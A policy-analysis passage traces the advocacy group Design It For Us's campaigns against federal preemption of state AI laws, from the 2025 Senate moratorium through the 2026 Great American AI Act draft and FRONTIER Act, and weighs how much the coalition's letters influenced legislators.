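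Design It For Us seems to have represented what young people thought. In the YouGov survey that Toscano and Hayden reported, 70% of Americans aged 18 to 34 opposed the moratorium and 10% supported it. Among all voters, 55% opposed it and 18% supported it. In Common Sense Media's own poll, more than four in five voters opposed it, but they were answering a leading question about whether Congress should "force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

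Samara Gorton, a coalition member about to start her last year of high school, made a longer case in Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, which she wrote in response to the five-year text. She pointed to two laws that New York had just enacted, one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and the other on AI companions. The companion law was the better example because it regulates only AI and so would have faced the burden test directly. The deal listed laws on abuse material among its exemptions, and courts are unlikely to find those laws too burdensome.

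Gorton wrote as a teen advocate for Common Sense Media, and only her biography mentions her membership of Design It For Us, so the article probably shouldn't count as the coalition's work. Common Sense Media had already published another teenager's argument, *Congress Risks Failing the Next Generation on AI* (2025), on 5 June. Gorton appealed to New York's two senators, both Democrats whose party already opposed the ban, and to Thune, the Republican leader.

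### Did the letters move any votes?

Opponents in the Senate clearly found the letters useful. Blackburn's office put the 27 June letter on its website, and she shared it the next day. "We must stand with them," she wrote of the organisations opposing the ban, according to Encode AI. Cantwell's staff hosted the 30 June letter. But both senators already opposed the moratorium, and Blackburn announced her deal with Cruz a day after sharing the first letter, so citing the alliance evidently didn't commit her to its demand to strike the whole provision.

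There is better evidence that the 30 June letter mattered. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who heads IAPP's Washington office, wrote in IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* that Blackburn's reversal "appears to have been sparked by" the letter from 130 organisations. By his account, she backed out when Cruz would not remove the burden test. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) also reports that she backed out after groups seized on the loophole.

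This is the strongest evidence that the letters mattered, but it is fairly weak. Zweifel-Keegan hedged, and he cited nobody in Blackburn's office. The letter's main point was also circulating widely in Washington by then. Arnold and Bullock had made it on Sunday evening, and several other groups repeated it on Monday. Meanwhile, conservative activist Mike Davis and podcaster Steve Bannon were telling Bannon's audience about a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

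Blackburn's explanation was that the text did too little for "kids, creators and conservatives", which suggests that she was under pressure from more than one group. The letter discussed children and creators at length but did not mention conservatives, many of whom distrusted technology companies because they believed social media platforms had suppressed their speech.

Other reporters gave conservatives more of the credit. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes "a relentless campaign" by Republican governors, lawmakers, think tanks and activists, and mentions children's safety groups once. Davis told AP he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) emphasises Davis and Bannon, and notes that Trump never said anything specific about the ban.

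These accounts are compatible. Conservative activists made it safer for a Republican to defy Cruz, while the children's groups made the compromise hard for Blackburn to defend. She had campaigned for KOSA alongside many of those groups and would need them again, so she had more reason than most senators to care when they told her that her deal would hurt children. Design It For Us also campaigned for KOSA. If it influenced the outcome, it most likely did so through this pressure on Blackburn, but that is an inference, and it applies equally to dozens of other signatories.

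The letters are even harder to connect to anyone else's vote. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that after Blackburn withdrew, the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, and Cruz told him "The night is young". Within hours Cruz had lost almost all his support. The senators who switched that night already had the letter, and they switched after Blackburn's position and the likely result had changed.

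### Who claimed the credit

Several allies claimed some credit for the moratorium's defeat. ARI said that it had helped to organise the 130 groups and a separate letter from 260 state legislators, and had held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers (MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*). Demand Progress (2025) said that its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies", a broader subject than the moratorium. Accountable Tech (2025) said that it had joined dozens of organisations in generating thousands of calls and messages to senators, but did not name Design It For Us. These figures can't be added together, because the groups shared petitions and many people probably signed or called more than once.

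A group's activities are also easier to count than its influence is to measure. ParentsSOS, a group of parents who have lost children to online harms, had signed both June letters, but in *Last week, the Senate helped American families protect their kids online* it thanked the senators who sponsored the amendment and claimed no credit.

Design It For Us has claimed just as little credit for this campaign, though it has claimed more for others. As of February 2026, its achievements page, *We're demanding a better online world for everyone*, covered the design codes and KOSA but not the moratorium.

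## What has the coalition done about state AI laws since the vote?

Design It For Us has continued to oppose preemption since the Senate's 99–1 vote, mostly by adding its name to campaigns that other organisations lead. It was most active in spring 2026, when it joined an effort to persuade a Massachusetts congresswoman not to back a bipartisan AI bill. She backed it anyway, but her latest version would let states give people stronger protections than federal law does.

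In July 2025, the coalition joined the children's alliance in asking congressional leaders not to revive the moratorium. The groups also said what they wanted from AI laws, including audits, safety testing before and after release, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. This seems to be the fullest AI programme that Design It For Us has endorsed. A year later, the bill that the coalition opposed included some of the same measures.

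### The defence bill

In November 2025 House Republicans were looking for another bill to which they could attach preemption of state AI laws. Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that they were considering the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill (Tech Oversight Project, *ALERT*, 2025). A day later Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on AI (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025).

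Congress passes a defence bill every year, so opponents of an unrelated provision may have to hold up the whole bill to stop it. The Byrd rule does not apply to the defence bill, so Republicans no longer had to tie the moratorium to broadband money, but they needed Democratic votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Massachusetts senators Markey and Warren (2025) told fellow Democrats that they had "direct control" over whether the moratorium became law and urged them to oppose any defence bill that contained it.

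Design It For Us signed a protest letter to congressional leaders, Demand Progress's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). More than 250 organisations signed it, according to Demand Progress's *250+ Orgs to Congress*. The coalition had not signed either of Demand Progress's letters against the moratorium that spring, so it was now working with a wider set of allies, including unions, musicians and environmental groups. Much of the letter is about hiring, housing and health care, and only a few passages are about children.

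The signatories warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". That was probably too strong, since Republicans do not seem to have published any wording yet and the last version of the moratorium left at least some ordinary consumer law in force. The signatories had a better argument about evidence. A regulator who suspects a hiring tool of discriminating needs to know how it works, and state AI laws can require companies to disclose that information. Without those laws, an old discrimination law would still apply but be harder to enforce.

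Congress left preemption out of the final bill. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) noted that two legislative attempts to preempt state AI laws had failed by April 2026. The need for Democratic votes probably mattered more than any letter. Punchbowl had also pointed out that leaders don't like additions that reduce support for the defence bill, and some conservative Republicans did not want a blanket pause without a federal standard to replace the state laws.

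### The executive order and a petition with one signature

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order worked through federal agencies. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would also lose BEAD money meant for purposes other than building networks. Cruz had tried to write similar financial pressure into the budget bill.

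Other parts of the order depended on federal agencies. The Commerce Department had to identify state AI laws it considered onerous. The Federal Communications Commission would then consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain how far the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws.

The order only partly protected state child-safety laws. It directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would leave those laws alone, but this exemption did not cover the task force, which could still challenge them in court.

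The agencies moved slowly. In June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, complained that the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation, so the communications regulator was still waiting for it. On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which covers the dispute, indicates that neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling by late November.

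Colorado did weaken its AI Act in May 2026, when Governor Polis signed a replacement. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, but no court had ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed, but Polis had already favoured a federal pause in 2025, so he may have needed little persuading.

There is little public record of Design It For Us's response to the order. Four days after Trump signed the order, a Change.org petition titled *Protect state AI safety laws from federal interference* appeared. It names ParentsTogether, Design It For Us and the child-safety group Heat Initiative as sponsors. It praises New York, Illinois, Tennessee and Utah for passing AI safety measures and asks leaders in Washington to oppose any federal measure that would weaken them. The officials it lists as decision-makers are three California Democrats.

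The petition had only one signature by March 2026, but that is a poor measure of support for the campaign because the page links to a separate letter on ParentsTogether's website, where most supporters presumably went. The three sponsors' names come directly after that link, so the groups may have sponsored the letter while an individual supporter posted the petition.

### The Great American AI Act

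Supporters of preemption had meanwhile scaled back their request. In January 2026 dozens of free-market and industry groups signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which asks Congress to temporarily override "certain" state AI laws while it writes national rules. The signers, including NetChoice, the trade association fighting the coalition's design codes in court, argued that a few states were setting standards for the whole country. In March the White House published its own framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

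Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the effort in the House and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had opposed the moratorium, joined him. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment before formal introduction.

The draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes that phrase from section 121. The draft is much narrower than the moratorium, which also covered how people use AI. It is close to the split between training and use that Kevin Frazier had recommended.

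The draft's effect on state laws about the most advanced models is less clear. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would not override an Illinois bill, passed in May, that requires more transparency about the largest models. In MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, ARI read the text as covering every state law that regulates a model before its release. Courts might have had to decide whether requiring developers to publish safety information counts as regulating a model's development.

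In exchange, the draft would place federal duties on developers of these "frontier" models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists rules on transparency, critical safety incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and independent organisations to verify developers' safety practices. Most businesses that only use AI would have no new duties under these rules, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

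Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI needed more uniform rules and that a law on it would last only "if it's written by both parties", as they put it in a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte said the framework would promote innovation and protect Americans from emerging risks. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) gave another reason for federal legislation. It argued that a problem with frontier AI had recently caught the government by surprise, and that the government had improvised a heavy-handed response on doubtful legal authority, without due process for the company concerned.

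The most precise objection came from more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states, in a letter that ARI and MacKenzie published in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. The draft would override state laws on the development of any AI model, but its main federal duties would apply only to frontier developers. So a state rule against training a small image generator on child abuse material could be overridden with no federal rule to replace it. The lawmakers also expected companies to use the clause in court to challenge laws that Congress never meant to override.

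Other opponents were less careful. Issue One's *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy* predicts that the bill would wipe out "dozens of state laws", including laws on child safety. But many of these laws regulate online services or people who misuse AI, and a ban on regulating "development" would probably leave them in force, so Kids Codes look fairly safe. State laws on AI companions are at greater risk, because a company might have to retrain its model to comply and could then argue that the state was regulating development.

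The draft also had critics whose objections went beyond preemption. The House Democrats' commission on AI judged it inadequate. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### The campaign aimed at Trahan

On 21 May, before the draft came out, Design It For Us was one of more than 40 organisations that joined the Tech Oversight Project (2026) in asking Trahan to leave the negotiations and reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws. They reminded her that she had helped them defeat the moratorium and that parents and youth advocates had long trusted her.

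The signatories, who did not have the text of the preemption proposal, named Kids Codes and a Massachusetts law against sexual deepfakes as laws it could threaten. These turned out to be poor examples. The deepfake law punishes people who share images, so a limit on regulating how companies develop models should not affect it.

The coalition also backed a petition asking Trahan not to cosponsor preemption legislation. The petition's other backers were ARI, Demand Progress, Encode, Public Citizen and the Acton-area branch of Indivisible, a progressive network of local groups. Over 3,800 Massachusetts voters had signed by the time the groups announced it, according to Billen in *Voters Warn Trahan*. ARI later wrote of "thousands" without giving a new total.

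That is a modest number for a state, and the groups did not say how many signers lived in Trahan's district, one of nine in Massachusetts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Demand Progress and Public Citizen collected far more names, over 25,000, for a separate petition to the House Democrats' AI commission. ARI's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* does not list Design It For Us among the backers.

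The coalition's own contribution to the Massachusetts campaign came from its policy lead, Kaitlynn Cherry, who spoke as a young person living in the state and described her generation's anxiety about unregulated AI. She called preemption "AI amnesty" and asked Trahan to reject any bill that "wipes out states' rights to regulate in this area". The coalition had spoken for young people in general in its 2025 statement on the Cruz–Blackburn deal, but this time it had a named official with a local connection to the politician it was trying to persuade.

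### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The petition failed in its immediate aim. Trahan released the draft with Obernolte in June, and on 23 July she became an original cosponsor of its successor, the FRONTIER Act. This stand-alone bill took up the draft's proposals on frontier models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would set requirements based on a developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

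The new bill also overrides less state law. States could not place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses and people who use AI, set rules for their own purchases and, most importantly for Design It For Us, protect minors. This addresses many of the children's groups' objections to the June draft, although a company could still dispute whether a particular law protects minors.

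On 19 November Trahan published an outline that goes further. She now proposes "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reports that this rewrite is under way as Democrats prepare to take control of the House in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, its sponsors could introduce a new version.

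Trahan's position has therefore moved towards what the letter-writers wanted. The petition may have helped, but so may the state lawmakers, criticism from her own party and the midterm elections. Design It For Us does not appear to have taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act or the November outline.

### Does it oppose all federal AI law?

The coalition has campaigned for federal laws on children's safety and privacy since 2023, and in the letters it signed about AI, it also asked for federal protections. The November 2025 letter called for both federal protections and "the ability of their states to lead". In May 2026 the signatories offered to help Trahan write a federal baseline that would leave states like Massachusetts free to act.

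The coalition gives a high priority to keeping states free to regulate AI. It backed the campaign against the bill even though the June draft contained audits and whistleblower protections, which the coalition had endorsed in July 2025. It seems to have judged that these federal gains mattered less than the state powers that would be lost. That judgment is easier to understand given that the coalition's successes have come in Maryland and Vermont, while the bills it supports in Congress have repeatedly stalled.

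The Youth AI Privacy Act would have been an easy bill for the coalition to support. It would limit how chatbots use what a child has told them, ban advertising to minors through chatbots, and stop companies from training models on minors' personal data except for safety purposes. It would also restrict features that keep children engaged, such as push notifications and typing bubbles, and would let states pass stronger rules. In these respects, it resembles a Kids Code for chatbots.

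Yet Design It For Us did not sign the 4 August letter in which 15 organisations urged the Senate Commerce Committee to approve the bill (EPIC, 2026). The Young People's Alliance, Fairplay and ParentsTogether Action did. The coalition's absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because the list was short and Encode was missing from it too. But the letter does not show that the coalition supports federal AI laws of this kind.

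It is harder to tell whether the coalition would support Trahan's November proposal. In a May letter, the coalition and its allies asked her to promise not to support any federal AI bill "that preempts state law". Read literally, that rules out even a federal minimum, because a minimum overrides weaker state laws. The rest of the letter suggests they would accept a minimum if states could exceed it. They might still object to how the proposal compares state and federal laws. For example, a state could require fewer audits than the federal law but impose much heavier penalties, and a judge would then have to decide which law protects people more.
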